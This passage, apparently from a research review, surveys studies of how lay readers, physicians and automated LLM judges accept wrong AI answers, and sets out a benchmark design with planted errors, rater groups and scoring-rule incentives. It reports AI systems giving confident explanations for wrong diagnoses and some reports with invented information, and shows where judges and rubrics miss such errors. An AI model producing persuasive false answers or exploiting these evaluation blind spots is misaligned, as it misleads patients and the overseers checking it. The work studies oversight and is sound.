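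A panel's verdict also depends on whether it scores general qualities or details specific to the case. Shah and colleagues compared primary care physicians with AI systems in 120 simulated video consultations. Hospital residents played the patients and scored each consultation on general scales from 1 to 5 and on a checklist written for that case. On the general scales, Google's AI system came fairly close to the physicians, scoring 82% for the quality of the treatment plan, compared with their 90%. On the checklists, it scored 67% for spotting danger signs, compared with 87% for the physicians. In a case of depression, it didn't properly check for a risk of self-harm.

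The system stayed articulate and professional even while it left out important questions, whereas the human physicians were less fluent when they were less sure of the condition. A general impression can therefore be a worse guide to an AI's competence than to a person's. The checklists were also more consistent. When two residents played the same case, their rankings of the physicians and AI systems had a correlation of 0.71 for danger signs and 0.14 for how clearly the doctor explained things. (The residents knew when they were talking to a human physician, which may have affected their scores.)

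General scores can miss errors even when the raters don't know who wrote each report. In *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (Xie, Tang and colleagues, 2026), sixty practicing physicians wrote reports on real cases. A separate panel of five senior specialists scored these reports and those of 16 models without knowing who had written which. The best model scored an average of 0.67 points higher than the physicians on a five-point scale. Closer examination of the prescriptions then revealed discrepancies in herbs and doses, and some reports contained invented information.

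### Lay readers and an old model's medical answers

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, had physicians set the labels and used lay people as the audience. They took 150 questions with doctors' replies from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer the public. They had GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, answer the same questions.

Four physicians then judged whether each AI answer was accurate, choosing "yes," "maybe" or "no." An answer counted as highly accurate if no physician said "no" and at most two said "maybe." By that rule, 56% were highly accurate and 44% were of low accuracy. The paper also gives the rule as a score, with 3 points for "yes," 2 for "maybe," 1 for "no" and a pass mark of 10. The two versions conflict, because an answer with three "yes" votes and one "no" would score 10 and pass under the second but fail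 under the first.

The researchers recruited 300 lay participants for three experiments. In the one that measured belief, 96 people each read ten answers without knowing who had written them.

| | Doctors' answers | AI, high accuracy | AI, low accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthiness (1–5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Would follow the advice (1–5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
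| Understood the answer (1–5) | 3.97 | 4.58 | 4.48 |

Treating the low-accuracy answers as wrong gives a d′ of 0.52 and a criterion (c) of −1.39. Participants noticed some difference in quality but were strongly biased toward accepting answers. The 87% isn't quite a false acceptance rate, because an answer with one "yes" and three "maybe" votes counted as low accuracy even though no physician called it wrong.

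The results also may not mean that people trust AI more than doctors, because the doctors' replies were quick posts on a website. Some had spelling mistakes and broken sentences, and participants found them harder to understand. The three kinds of answer averaged 40 to 47 words, so length can't explain the difference.

In another experiment, each participant saw every answer under the same randomly chosen label: doctor, AI or doctor assisted by AI. The labels mostly had little effect, but participants trusted the highly accurate AI answers more when they were labelled as a doctor's than as AI's (p = .013). The same comparison showed no significant difference for the low-accuracy answers (p = .49). With only about 33 people per label, these results don't show that the label's effect depends on the accuracy of the answers.

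Knowing the source had a larger effect on physicians. Three of the four who had set the labels later rated the doctors' answers too, knowing who had written each answer. They rated the AI answers as clearly less accurate and less complete than the doctors' answers. Six other physicians rated both kinds of answer without knowing the source and found no significant difference. The two groups were different people, so differing standards may explain part of the contrast. But it could also mean that the original labels were too harsh on the AI answers, which would make lay readers look more gullible than they were.

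Experts who set the labels should therefore not know whether a person or a model wrote an answer, or which model wrote it. Lay raters can know that they are reading AI text, as chatbot users do, as long as they get the same information about every answer.

### Explanations of skin diagnoses

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Nature Medicine*, provides the most direct comparison of lay and expert readers. In the first part of the study, 623 lay people each looked at 12 photographs and decided whether they showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. An image-recognition model also classified each photograph, and the researchers chose the photographs so that the model was right on ten and wrong on two.

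Some participants saw only the model's verdict and confidence. Others also saw a heatmap of the important areas, a set of similar images or a written explanation. OpenAI's language model GPT-4V wrote the explanations, which supported the verdict whether it was right or wrong. The table shows the change in people's accuracy, in percentage points, when they saw the AI's advice.

| Shown to lay participants | AI right | AI wrong |
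|---|---|---|
| Verdict and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| With heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| With written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The AI's verdict accounts for most of each of the two figures people usually quote, 13 and 21 points. The written explanation added 4.8 points when the AI was right and took away another 6.5 when it was wrong. In both cases it made people more willing to accept the verdict, much as Claude's arguments did in the quiz experiment.

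People with written explanations still gained 7.7 points overall because the AI was right on ten of the twelve photographs. If people reacted the same way to a less accurate AI, the explanations would do more harm than good when the AI was right less than about 58% of the time. The instructions given to GPT-4V may have encouraged a confident tone, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge, so the result may not hold for more cautious explanations.

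The second part of the study involved 153 primary care physicians. Their accuracy rose by 21.5 points with AI advice overall and didn't fall significantly when the AI was wrong. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article by Columbia's biomedical informatics department, calls this a firewall. In the article, Xu suggests that experts check an explanation against what they already know, while less experienced people treat the explanation as part of the evidence.

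That may well be true, but the physicians had a much harder task. They had to name the disease from a photograph, with hundreds of possibilities. Without AI, their first choice was right only 11.5% of the time, so bad advice could not lower their accuracy much. Their accuracy also wouldn't change if they replaced a wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong one. The result therefore doesn't show that physicians resisted the AI's errors.

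Xu and colleagues recognized that the tasks weren't comparable and gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students. The students were more often "deferential" than the physicians, meaning they got cases right only when the AI was right. This is better evidence that expertise matters, but the measure doesn't separate deference from lack of knowledge. Someone who ignored the AI's advice and was right 11.5% of the time would miss two cases in a row 78% of the time, and could then count as deferential.

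Some participants made their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's, and others saw the AI's first. Among physicians who got written explanations, the share who were deferential was 19 points higher when they saw the AI's diagnosis first. Among lay people, the average increase was 8.4 points, which wasn't statistically significant. Final accuracy was about the same in either order for both groups. Cohen and colleagues' puzzle experiment also suggested that people are harder to sway once they have committed to an answer.

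### Physicians and students judging the same labels

Physicians and medical students also differed in Kim, Chng and colleagues (2026), *A doctrine-grounded visual question answering dataset for Tactical Combat Casualty Care*. The dataset consists of questions about videos of battlefield first aid. AI models had labeled each scene with the treatment it showed, such as a tourniquet or a chest seal. Two physicians and two medical students judged the same 88 labels, rating each as correct, unclear or wrong.

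Both physicians accepted 69% of the labels, and the students accepted 93% and 94%. At least one physician questioned 30 labels, and the students accepted 23 of those. The physicians mostly called the doubtful labels unclear (20% and 23%) rather than wrong (10% and 8%), often because two devices looked alike or the scene showed only part of a procedure. It seems the students mainly didn't know what else the picture could show. Ratings limited to accept or reject would hide this kind of difference.

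The contrast is less clear for the written answers, which quoted official medical guidance. On how to carry out a procedure, one student rated 93% of the answers fully correct and the other 41%. The physician trained in battlefield care also rated 93% fully correct, and the other physician 68%. With only two people in each group and such large differences within each, it is impossible to say how much of any gap between the groups comes from expertise. Kim and colleagues didn't use the ratings to change the labels, and describe the ratings as a sign of how hard an item is rather than a final verdict.

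### When expertise protects

Experienced specialists can believe an error that appears to be backed by evidence. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 dermatology physicians, 20 of whom had at least ten years' experience after residency, to answer 16 questions each. The physicians then saw an AI's answer with citations, judged whether the sources supported it and could change their own answer.

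In 48 cases, the physician's initial answer was right and the AI's was wrong. Physicians kept their answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they saw no support for the AI in its citations, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought a citation supported it. The citations weren't randomly assigned, so this doesn't prove that they changed physicians' minds. Physicians who already find an answer persuasive may read its sources generously, and errors that appear to have support may also be more plausible. Overall, with the AI, physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

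Training in AI doesn't remove the problem either. In the trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, physicians who had all had such training could choose to consult ChatGPT's advice on six cases. One group got advice with deliberate errors in three cases, and the other got advice without errors. According to AI-Rx, a healthcare newsletter, the group given errors scored 73.3% on average and the other group 84.9%. If the whole gap comes from the three altered cases, the errors lowered the average score on each by about 23 points. The trial had no group without AI advice, so it doesn't show whether physicians given the flawed advice would have done better with none.

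AI advice also sometimes misled experts examining tissue samples. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts estimated the share of tumor cells, with and without AI help, in 560 assessments. They switched to the AI's side of a clinical threshold only 67 times, but 38 of those switches were from right to wrong. The paper reports a 7% rate for these errors, which is 38 out of all 560 assessments. The AI can't have been wrong in all 560, so the rate among cases where its advice was wrong must be higher.

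Experts can make the opposite mistake and reject good advice. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) describes earlier research in which professional forecasters relied less on an algorithm's advice than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result. In signal detection terms, expertise had made them stricter about accepting advice but no better at telling good advice from bad.

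Experts' knowledge also helps only if they use it. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors in Scholarly Question-Answering* (2026), ten scholars tested an AI system on literature from their own field. Only one set out to check whether its citations were correct, and the others found wrong citations only by accident. The researchers who voted on SciArena did favor answers whose citations supported their claims, but a mismatch between citation and claim may be easier to notice when two answers are shown side by side.

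Giving lay people a checklist doesn't seem to make up for their lack of expertise. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), non-experts judged an AI's answers to specialist questions, some with the help of AI-written guidelines on what to look up. The guidelines didn't improve their judgments, and in the first round people who had them did worse. The guidelines themselves may be part of the reason, since experts thought only about half of the guidelines' high-priority questions would have led a non-expert in a useful direction.

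## Automated judges and planted errors

Expert panels are slow and expensive, so many evaluations use a language model as the judge. The model can assess whether an answer is right, as an expert would, or predict whether readers would believe it.

An automated judge may be good at detecting errors but bad at predicting whether people will believe them, or the reverse. A perfect expert would reject every wrong answer, so anyone who used its verdicts to predict belief would conclude that nobody falls for errors. Researchers can check a judge's expertise against reference labels, but to check how well it predicts belief, they need ordinary people's ratings of the same answers, including wrong ones that people accept.

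### How to plant an error

Labeling every claim in a long answer takes a lot of expert time. Planting an error avoids most of this work, because researchers only need to know that one version of the answer is worse than the other:

1. Take a question and a good answer to it.
2. Choose a mistake that the answer could contain. A wrong dose, for example, requires an answer that mentions a drug.
3. Insert the mistake, changing as few words as possible and keeping the style the same.
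4. Check that the mistake is really there, that it matters and that the text still reads naturally.
5. Have the same judge grade both versions separately, with the same instructions.
6. Count how often the original scores higher (a win), the same (a tie) or lower (a loss).

The share of wins plus half the share of ties works like an AUC, where 0.5 is chance. Since the two versions have the same length, tone and formatting, the judge can't tell them apart by style.

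### Medical rubrics that miss wrong doses

In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) applied this method to three medical benchmarks, including HealthBench. All three grade answers with rubrics, lists of criteria that each add or subtract points. OpenAI's o3 wrote the original answers, and other models inserted errors of 13 types. In one answer about a child's ear infection, a model replaced acetaminophen and ibuprofen with aspirin, which can cause a dangerous illness in children.

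| Benchmark | Pairs | Wins | Ties | Losses | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 1,921 | 31.1% | 57.7% | 11.2% | 0.599 |
| LiveMedBench | 2,700 | 16.1% | 76.6% | 7.3% | 0.544 |
| HealthBench Professional | 1,723 | 7.0% | 89.2% | 3.7% | 0.516 |

Most of the errors left the score unchanged, and the number of wins, where the original answer outscored the version with the error, probably overstates how many errors the judge caught. An added error should rarely improve an answer, so most losses are probably grading noise, which should produce about as many accidental wins. Subtracting losses from wins leaves about 20% for HealthBench, 9% for LiveMedBench and 3% for HealthBench Professional. Researchers can measure the noise directly by also grading pairs that differ only by a harmless edit.

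Twelve clinicians reviewed 117 of the HealthBench pairs, with two clinicians reviewing each pair. In 80.3% of reviews, they said the error could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. The table compares their opinions with the HealthBench scores for some of the error types. Each figure in the last column comes from only 18 reviews.

| Planted error | Wins | Ties | Losses | Reviews saying it could change care |
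|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advises waiting when care is urgent | 72.8% | 23.6% | 3.7% | 100% |
| Wrong treatment | 60.5% | 34.0% | 5.6% | 94% |
| Important step left out | 33.6% | 55.8% | 10.6% | 94% |
| Wrong dose | 19.9% | 68.5% | 11.6% | 100% |
| Invented evidence | 18.8% | 65.6% | 15.6% | 50% |
| Wrong threshold, such as a blood pressure target | 15.8% | 71.9% | 12.3% | 100% |

Every reviewer thought the wrong doses and thresholds mattered, yet the scores seldom fell. Rubric writers can foresee that an answer about chest pain should recommend urgent care, but they can't list every number an answer might get wrong. Longer rubrics produced fewer ties, but the AUC barely improved because the extra criteria also produced losses.

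The judge's errors also depended on which model graded. When three models graded the same 2,039 HealthBench pairs, any two of them agreed on the result (win, tie or loss) for only 51% to 59% of pairs, with κ between 0.20 and 0.32. When one model graded a set of pairs twice, κ was 0.765. A pair's result changes easily because a single changed verdict on any criterion usually turns a tie into a win or a loss.

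The models agreed much more on criteria written for a particular question (κ of 0.75 to 0.82) than on criteria shared by many questions (0.31 to 0.61). A judge is therefore more dependable when its instructions specify the fact to check.

Farrow and colleagues also looked up each claim on the web. Among 380 pairs whose scores had tied, the web search flagged the planted error about 78% of the time. But it also flagged claims in 55.3% of the original answers, and nobody checked how many of those claims were real errors.

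### Missing facts in clinical notes

A judge can also overlook what an answer leaves out. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) studied this in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, using notes of medical consultations, which AI "scribes" now often draft. They compared complete notes with versions that lacked one fact (293 pairs) or had one fact added or altered (202 pairs). The judge graded each note against the transcript of the consultation.

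The eight versions of the judge differed in what they checked, whether they gave a verdict or a score, and how many times they answered. The AUC was between 0.79 and 0.94 for added or altered facts but only 0.50 to 0.63 for missing ones. In practice, a judge is given one note, with no complete version to compare it with. One version flagged 42% of the incomplete notes, but it also flagged 32% of the complete ones.

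Fox and colleagues suggest that a judge has no text to examine when a fact is missing. They therefore had a model list the facts in the transcript and check the note for each one. Using separate calls to the model flagged 24.6% of incomplete notes and 2.7% of complete ones, while using a single long prompt flagged 36.9% and 6.2%. The formulas in the first section give sensitivities (d′) of 1.24 and 1.20, so the single prompt flagged more notes but was no better at telling incomplete notes from complete ones. Both methods missed most of the incomplete notes.

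These findings seem to conflict with the results from the medical rubrics, which caught omissions more often than wrong doses. But a rubric lists what an answer should contain, so an answer can lose points for a missing item but loses none for a wrong dose if no criterion mentions it. The judge in the clinical-note study had no such list. It could compare what was in the note with the transcript, but nothing prompted it to look for what was missing.

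People may not have the same blind spot. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught between a quarter and a third of the omissions and of the factual errors. The task was different, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### How planted errors differ from natural ones

A planted error replaces a correct fact in a model's answer. The model wrote the rest of the answer to fit the correct fact, so the text may contradict the error, which could make the error easier to find. When a model makes its own mistake, its explanation usually supports the mistake, as in the exam problems discussed earlier.

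Researchers also choose which errors to plant and how often. Invented evidence made up 436 of the 1,921 HealthBench pairs, and a set with more wrong treatments and less invented evidence would have produced a higher win rate. The overall win rate is therefore not an estimate of how many of a model's own errors the rubric would catch.

Creating a realistic omission can also take more than deleting a sentence. In the clinical notes, about a third of the candidate facts appeared in more than one place. When Fox and colleagues tried to remove every trace of a fact, 44% of the attempts failed their checks, usually because the fact was still there or the note no longer read naturally. Their best ordinary judge had an AUC of 0.69 when the fact was completely gone, but only 0.53 when it still appeared elsewhere in the note.

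They also tested the judges on 261 notes from commercial scribes, 87 of which had a confirmed omission. None of the thresholds they had set using planted errors carried over. A judge needs a new threshold and new estimates of its error rates when it is used on real errors instead of planted ones.

Planted errors are better for finding a judge's weaknesses than for showing that it is reliable. If a judge misses a tenfold overdose planted in an otherwise good answer, nobody should rely on it to catch overdoses. But a judge that catches planted overdoses may still miss the ones a model writes by mistake.

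### Judging research proposals

Some judgments have no definite error to plant. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could predict which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. Ten researchers scored 135 proposals written by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with four researchers scoring each one. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

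Two proposals could form a pair in the benchmark if the same researcher was strongly confident about both and scored them at least two points apart on a five-point scale. That researcher's preference became the label. Limiting how often each proposal could appear left 92 pairs.

The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched 60% of the labels, compared with an estimated 77% for people. To get the human figure, Baig and colleagues used the two researchers who hadn't discussed a proposal with the person who set the label. For each proposal, they picked one of those two researchers' scores at random, then checked which proposal in the pair had the better score. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

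Fable 5's lead could be partly luck. If all 19 models tested had guessed independently on the 92 pairs, the best would have scored about 60% on average. But Fable 5 improved with more reasoning, from 48% to 60% when comparing proposals and from 46% to 58% when scoring them one at a time, which suggests some real ability.

Fable 5 matched 69% of the labels when the two proposals answered different prompts (74 pairs). If that figure and the overall 60% come from the same setup, it matched only about 23% of the other 18 labels, far below chance. Baig and colleagues had asked the researchers not to focus on how well each proposal answered its prompt. They found that models gave this too much weight when both proposals answered the same prompt, and a judge that consistently applies the wrong standard can score below chance.

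Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance on this task, although Baig and colleagues count them among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

The labels are also less certain than an answer key. Before discussion, researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time. A reader of the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. Each researcher had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion. The benchmark therefore measures agreement with experts' quick judgments, and nobody yet knows which proposals would have led to better research.

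### Ranking models on questions with known answers

A judge that is often wrong about single answers can still rank models well. Remeli and Hardt (2026), in *Correct Looks Better*, used five benchmarks with known answers, in subjects such as grade-school mathematics and graduate-level science. A small OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20b, compared two answers to each question without the answer key and chose the one it judged more likely to be correct. They fitted a Bradley–Terry model to these choices and compared the resulting ranking with the models' actual accuracy.

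On four of the benchmarks, the ranking put 6% to 9% of model pairs in the wrong order. On SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, it misordered 20%. When the same judge was asked directly whether each answer was correct, 38.2% of pairs were misordered.

A simple calculation shows how this is possible. Suppose the judge picks the right answer with probability q when exactly one of the two is right, and otherwise chooses at random. If model A's accuracy is a and model B's is b, then:

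A's win rate = 0.5 + (q − 0.5)(a − b)

If A is right 80% of the time, B is right 60% of the time and q is 0.6, A wins 52% of comparisons. Over 10,000 comparisons the standard error is half a percentage point, so the judge would almost certainly rank A first, even though it picks the wrong answer 40% of the time when only one is right.

Style could make the ranking wrong. In the same example, a stylistic advantage of more than two percentage points would put B ahead, and in the French arena votes, one standard deviation more bold text gave an advantage of 2.6 points. Remeli and Hardt found that their rankings changed only slightly when they adjusted for style and for a judge's preference for its own family of models. But they left out models whose accuracies were less than one percentage point apart, where a small stylistic advantage would matter most.

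In almost 60% of comparisons, both answers were right or both were wrong. In those cases, the judge's choice depended partly on whether a response repeated text after its final answer. The more accurate model still tended to win, so features unrelated to whether a particular answer is correct can make the ranking more accurate as well as less.

These results may not apply to public arenas, where voters choose whichever answer they prefer. A ranking can replace an answer key for deciding which model is more accurate, but it doesn't show how often each model is right, so it can't be used to calculate false trust or how far approval exceeds accuracy.

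### Predicting what readers believe

In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as a judge to choose believable AI-written claims for a collection. The judge estimated how credible an average online reader would find each claim and whether people would share it. Two people then rated 180 of the claims for trustworthiness from 1 to 5, without knowing the judge's verdicts.

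Human raters gave the claims the judge had accepted an average of 3.24 and those it had rejected 2.95. The AUC was 0.594, so the judge's decisions only weakly predicted people's ratings. Those decisions also depended on whether people would share a claim, so the judge's credibility score is a fairer test. Its correlation with the average human rating was 0.22.

Disagreement between the two people explains little of this weak correlation. Their ratings correlated at 0.44, so their average has a reliability of about 0.61. A judge that perfectly predicted the average of many such raters would correlate at about 0.78 (the square root of 0.61) with the average of these two. Dividing 0.22 by 0.78 to correct for the disagreement gives 0.28, which is still weak.

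The people also compared pairs of claims. In 46 pairs, the judge had accepted one claim and rejected the other, and both people agreed on a winner. They chose the accepted claim in 29 of those pairs (63%, p = .10). Kanaan and colleagues present these results as a limitation of the judge and don't use the judge to measure how deceptive a text is.

Even a strong correlation would not have shown that the judge could predict which errors people believe, because annotators checked 150 of the accepted claims and found none that was verifiably false. The human raters also estimated how trustworthy an average reader would find each claim, rather than saying whether they believed it themselves.

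### Simulated people

Researchers can also ask a model to answer as a particular person. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o-mini played 50 American adults, using profiles based on real people's answers to more than 500 survey questions. These personas rated the believability of 240 false and 40 true claims from 1 to 7. In a separate group of 749 American adults, each person rated 20 of the same claims.

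Some personas and people first received a briefing on common persuasion techniques, with a reminder that using one doesn't make a claim false. The measure was the average rating of true claims minus the average rating of false ones.

| | Personas | People |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the briefing on the true–false difference | +1.29 points | +0.23 points (not significant) |
| AUC without briefing | 0.68 | 0.76 |
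| AUC with briefing | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Average rating of true claims without briefing | 4.03 | about 5.1 |

The briefing seemed more than five times as effective on personas as on people. With roughly 150 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the effect on people runs from about −0.1 to 0.6 points, well below the effect on personas. The briefing also raised the personas' belief in true claims by 0.66 points but left people's unchanged.

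The personas did get some patterns right. A short reminder to think about accuracy had no clear effect on either group, and the full briefing helped both groups more with unfamiliar claims than with familiar ones. Simulated readers may therefore help researchers decide which experiments to run with people.

The confidence interval for the personas' effect was narrow, from 1.23 to 1.34 points. But one model produced all 50 personas, so the interval mainly shows that this model responded consistently. A different model could give the opposite result. When Guo and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash the information about persuasion techniques without the reminder, the difference between its ratings of true and false claims shrank, whereas the same information had widened the difference for GPT-4o-mini.

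### What a judge can replace, and how to check it

An automated judge can do much of an expert's routine work, such as checking whether an answer contains a listed fact or ranking models whose accuracy clearly differs. Experts must first decide what it should check, including which facts to list, and they still have to settle disputed answers and look for errors that nobody expected.

Experts should check a judge used this way by labeling a random sample of real answers without seeing its verdicts. Researchers can then report the judge's hit rate and false acceptance rate separately. A false acceptance rate of 20%, measured on 100 wrong answers, has a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 28%. If only 5% of a model's answers are wrong, experts need to label about 2,000 answers to find 100 wrong ones. Labeling only the answers that the judge rejected would take less work, but it would leave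 out every error the judge missed.

None of these results supports replacing readers with a judge. Anyone who wants to try needs several people to rate each text, because individuals differ so much. If any two raters' scores correlate at 0.44, as in the study by Kanaan and colleagues, the average of ten raters has a reliability of about 0.89. A reasonable check would use 200 answers, half of them wrong, with ten ratings each, which takes 100 people if each person rates 20 answers.

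A benchmark that compares tones or layouts also needs human ratings of each version. A judge could predict average belief well and still misjudge how much a confident tone changes it, just as the personas greatly exaggerated the effect of the briefing. Researchers should repeat the check whenever they change the judge model.

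## Designing a benchmark: items, versions, raters, incentives and sample size

Suppose a team wants to know which of two models, A or B, gives wrong answers that the public more readily believes. The raters are lay people, and the main result will be the difference between the two models' false acceptance rates.

### Choosing the questions

Each question needs a settled answer, from an answer key or an expert panel, that raters can't easily check for themselves. In the exam-problem study by Palod and colleagues, false trust was 21% to 33%, depending on the explanation, among people who said they already knew the solution, and 44% to 54% among people who said they couldn't solve the problem. Raters still need enough background to follow an explanation, or they won't be able to tell a good one from a bad one.

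The team can find out what raters know by giving the questions to a separate group without any AI answers. Jones and colleagues did this with 90 students and 30 two-option questions. The students got 47% of the questions right on average, but only 19% of them correctly answered one labeled "canoe." A wrong AI answer to that question would match what most people already believed. The team should leave such questions out or report them separately.

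The assistant in the quiz experiments changed people's minds more easily when they were unsure of their answers, so a false acceptance rate depends on the questions as well as the model. Both models therefore need to answer the same questions.

Even then, how the team selects errors can reverse the result. In an invented example, models A and B answer the same 1,000 questions. A gets 200 wrong and B gets 300 wrong, including 120 that both get wrong.

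| | A's wrong answers accepted | B's wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Questions both got wrong | 50% of 120 | 60% of 120 |
| Questions only this model got wrong | 60% of 80 | 30% of 180 |
| All wrong answers | 54% of 200 | 42% of 300 |

Model B is more convincing on the questions both models get wrong, but less convincing across all its errors, because it also makes many obvious mistakes. Comparing shared errors shows which model is more convincing when both answer the same question wrongly. How likely people are to accept a given model's wrong answer is measured by the overall rate.

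If the team kept only the questions that A got wrong, A would score 54%, and B would score 60% on the 120 questions that both models got wrong. If it kept only the questions that B got wrong, A would score 50% and B 42%. The ranking would depend on which model the team used to find its questions.

Keeping only hard questions can bias the comparison in a similar way. A weaker model makes more mistakes on easy questions, where raters tend to catch them. Dropping those questions removes many of its least convincing errors, which raises its false acceptance rate.

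The team should therefore choose the questions before seeing either model's answers, run both models on all of them, and group the questions by which models got them right. It can then sample at random from each group and weight each group's results by its size. In the example above, the models differ on 260 of the 1,000 questions, so that group would need a larger sample than the 50 questions Wen and colleagues used.

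### Two versions of every answer

The team shows each answer in two versions, but never shows the same rater both. One is the model's original text. The other has the same content in a standard length and format, such as 150 words in plain paragraphs.

The original version shows how often people accept a model's wrong answers in the form they would normally see. The rewritten version shows how much of the difference between the models remains when length and format are equal. Suppose raters accept 50% of model A's wrong answers and 60% of model B's as originally written, but 51% and 54% after rewriting. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 3, so length and formatting seem to account for about 7 points of the original gap.

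This comparison works only if the rewriting changes nothing else. *Why Pay for Long Reasoning When Rewrite Do Trick?* (2026) had a model continue its work from either its earlier reasoning or a paraphrase of similar length (90% to 110% as many words). The model succeeded in 68 of 69 cases with the original and 59 of 69 with the paraphrase. The reader was a model rather than a person, but the result shows that matching the length of a text doesn't guarantee matching its content.

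Cutting text is also risky. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) reports that shortening answers to a target length also removed hedges, clarifying questions and lists. Removing a hedge changes the claim, for example from "may cause" to "causes". The common length should therefore be long enough for the fullest answers, even if the shorter ones need extra connecting words.

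A language model that rewrites an answer may also correct a mistake in it. Two people should therefore compare each rewrite with the original, without knowing which model wrote the answer or whether it is right. They mark any claim that is missing, new, altered, or stated with more or less certainty. If they find a difference, the team redoes the rewrite, and if the second version also differs, the team drops the question for both models. The team can also include some pairs with a deliberately altered claim to measure how many changes the checkers miss.

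A rewrite that keeps every claim can still differ in other ways. In an example from *RATE* (2024), a rewriter changes how a text begins and also fixes its typos, so comparing the original with the rewrite would mix the effects of the two changes. *RATE* proposes rewriting the text a second time to restore the original beginning, then comparing the two rewrites, neither of which has typos.

The team could do the same with a sample of answers by restoring their original length and format. If raters accept the restored texts as often as the originals, the rewriter's own style made little difference. The restored texts need the same check for changed claims.

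### Raters and what they know

The team assigns each rater at random to one model and one version, because a rater who has just caught several of one model's errors may become more suspicious of another's answers. Separate groups require more raters than having the same people take part in both conditions. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, recommend the latter where possible, because differences between strict and lenient people then mostly cancel out.

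Each rater judges 20 wrong answers and 20 right ones in random order. The team needs the right answers to calculate sensitivity, and including them keeps raters from learning to reject everything. The mix is the same for both models, so neither group of raters sees more errors. The team could split the work into two sessions, since participants in the JudgeGPT study began defaulting to "fake" after about 30 fragments.

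Raters' expectations also affect their verdicts. Suppose an answer has features that are twice as common in wrong answers as in right ones. A rater who expects 90% of answers to be right should put the chance that this one is right at 82%. A rater who expects half to be right should put it at 33%. The first would accept the answer and the second would reject it, even if they read it equally carefully.

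All raters should therefore get the same information about the error rate. Chatbot users rarely know the figure, so the instructions in the main study can say only that some answers are wrong. The team could tell a separate, randomly chosen group that half the answers are wrong, to see how much this changes the results. Nobody should learn which verdicts were correct until the end, because in the quiz experiments feedback changed how much people relied on the assistant.

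The time limit should suit the kind of reading the team wants to study. Wen and colleagues allowed several minutes per answer, but they note that people giving feedback to AI companies often spend only about a minute. With a limit of 90 seconds per answer, a rater would need at most an hour for 40 answers. The team should also record how long raters take.

If raters aren't allowed to search the web, the benchmark measures how convincing an answer is by itself. If they are, it measures how often an error survives whatever checking they do. Both are useful, but the rule has to be the same for everyone, and a ban is hard to enforce online. Wen and colleagues disabled copying in the programming task so that raters couldn't paste the code into ChatGPT. Jones and colleagues asked participants afterwards whether they had used outside sources, and told them that the answer wouldn't affect their pay.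 In the third experiment, 17 of the 455 participants who passed the attention checks said they had used outside sources.

### Paying for honest probabilities

Raters state the probability that each answer is correct, and the team counts anything above 50% as acceptance. A payment rule that gives raters the highest expected pay for stating what they really believe is called a proper scoring rule. One example is the quadratic bonus, also known as the Brier bonus. If r is the stated probability, y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and M is the maximum bonus, then:

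bonus = M × [1 − (y − r)²]

A rater who believes the answer has probability p of being right expects to lose this fraction of M:

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p)

The rater can't change the last term. The term (r − p)² is smallest when r equals p, so an honest answer pays best.

The bonuses used by Wen and colleagues didn't have this property. In the programming task, a correct verdict earned $9 at 100% confidence and $4 at 75%. An incorrect verdict earned $1 at 100% confidence and $2 at 75%, and choosing "unsure" always earned $2. If p is now the rater's belief that their preferred verdict is correct, the expected payments are:

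100% confidence: 9p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 8p

75% confidence: 4p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 2p

Claiming certainty has a higher expected payment whenever p is above one-sixth, which is always true for the verdict a rater prefers because its p is at least one-half. The table compares these expected payments with those from a quadratic bonus of up to $9.

| Rater's belief in preferred verdict | Wen: "unsure" | Wen: 75% | Wen: 100% | Quadratic: 50% | Quadratic: 75% | Quadratic: 100% |
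|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $2.00 | $3.00 | $5.00 | $6.75 | $6.19 | $4.50 |
| 75% | $2.00 | $3.50 | $7.00 | $6.75 | $7.31 | $6.75 |
| 90% | $2.00 | $3.80 | $8.20 | $6.75 | $7.99 | $8.10 |

Under the bonus scheme in the programming study, a rater with no idea whether a program worked would earn $5 on average by claiming certainty and $2 by admitting doubt. In the reading task, raters earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for an incorrect one, so they had no financial reason to distinguish 75% confidence from 100%.

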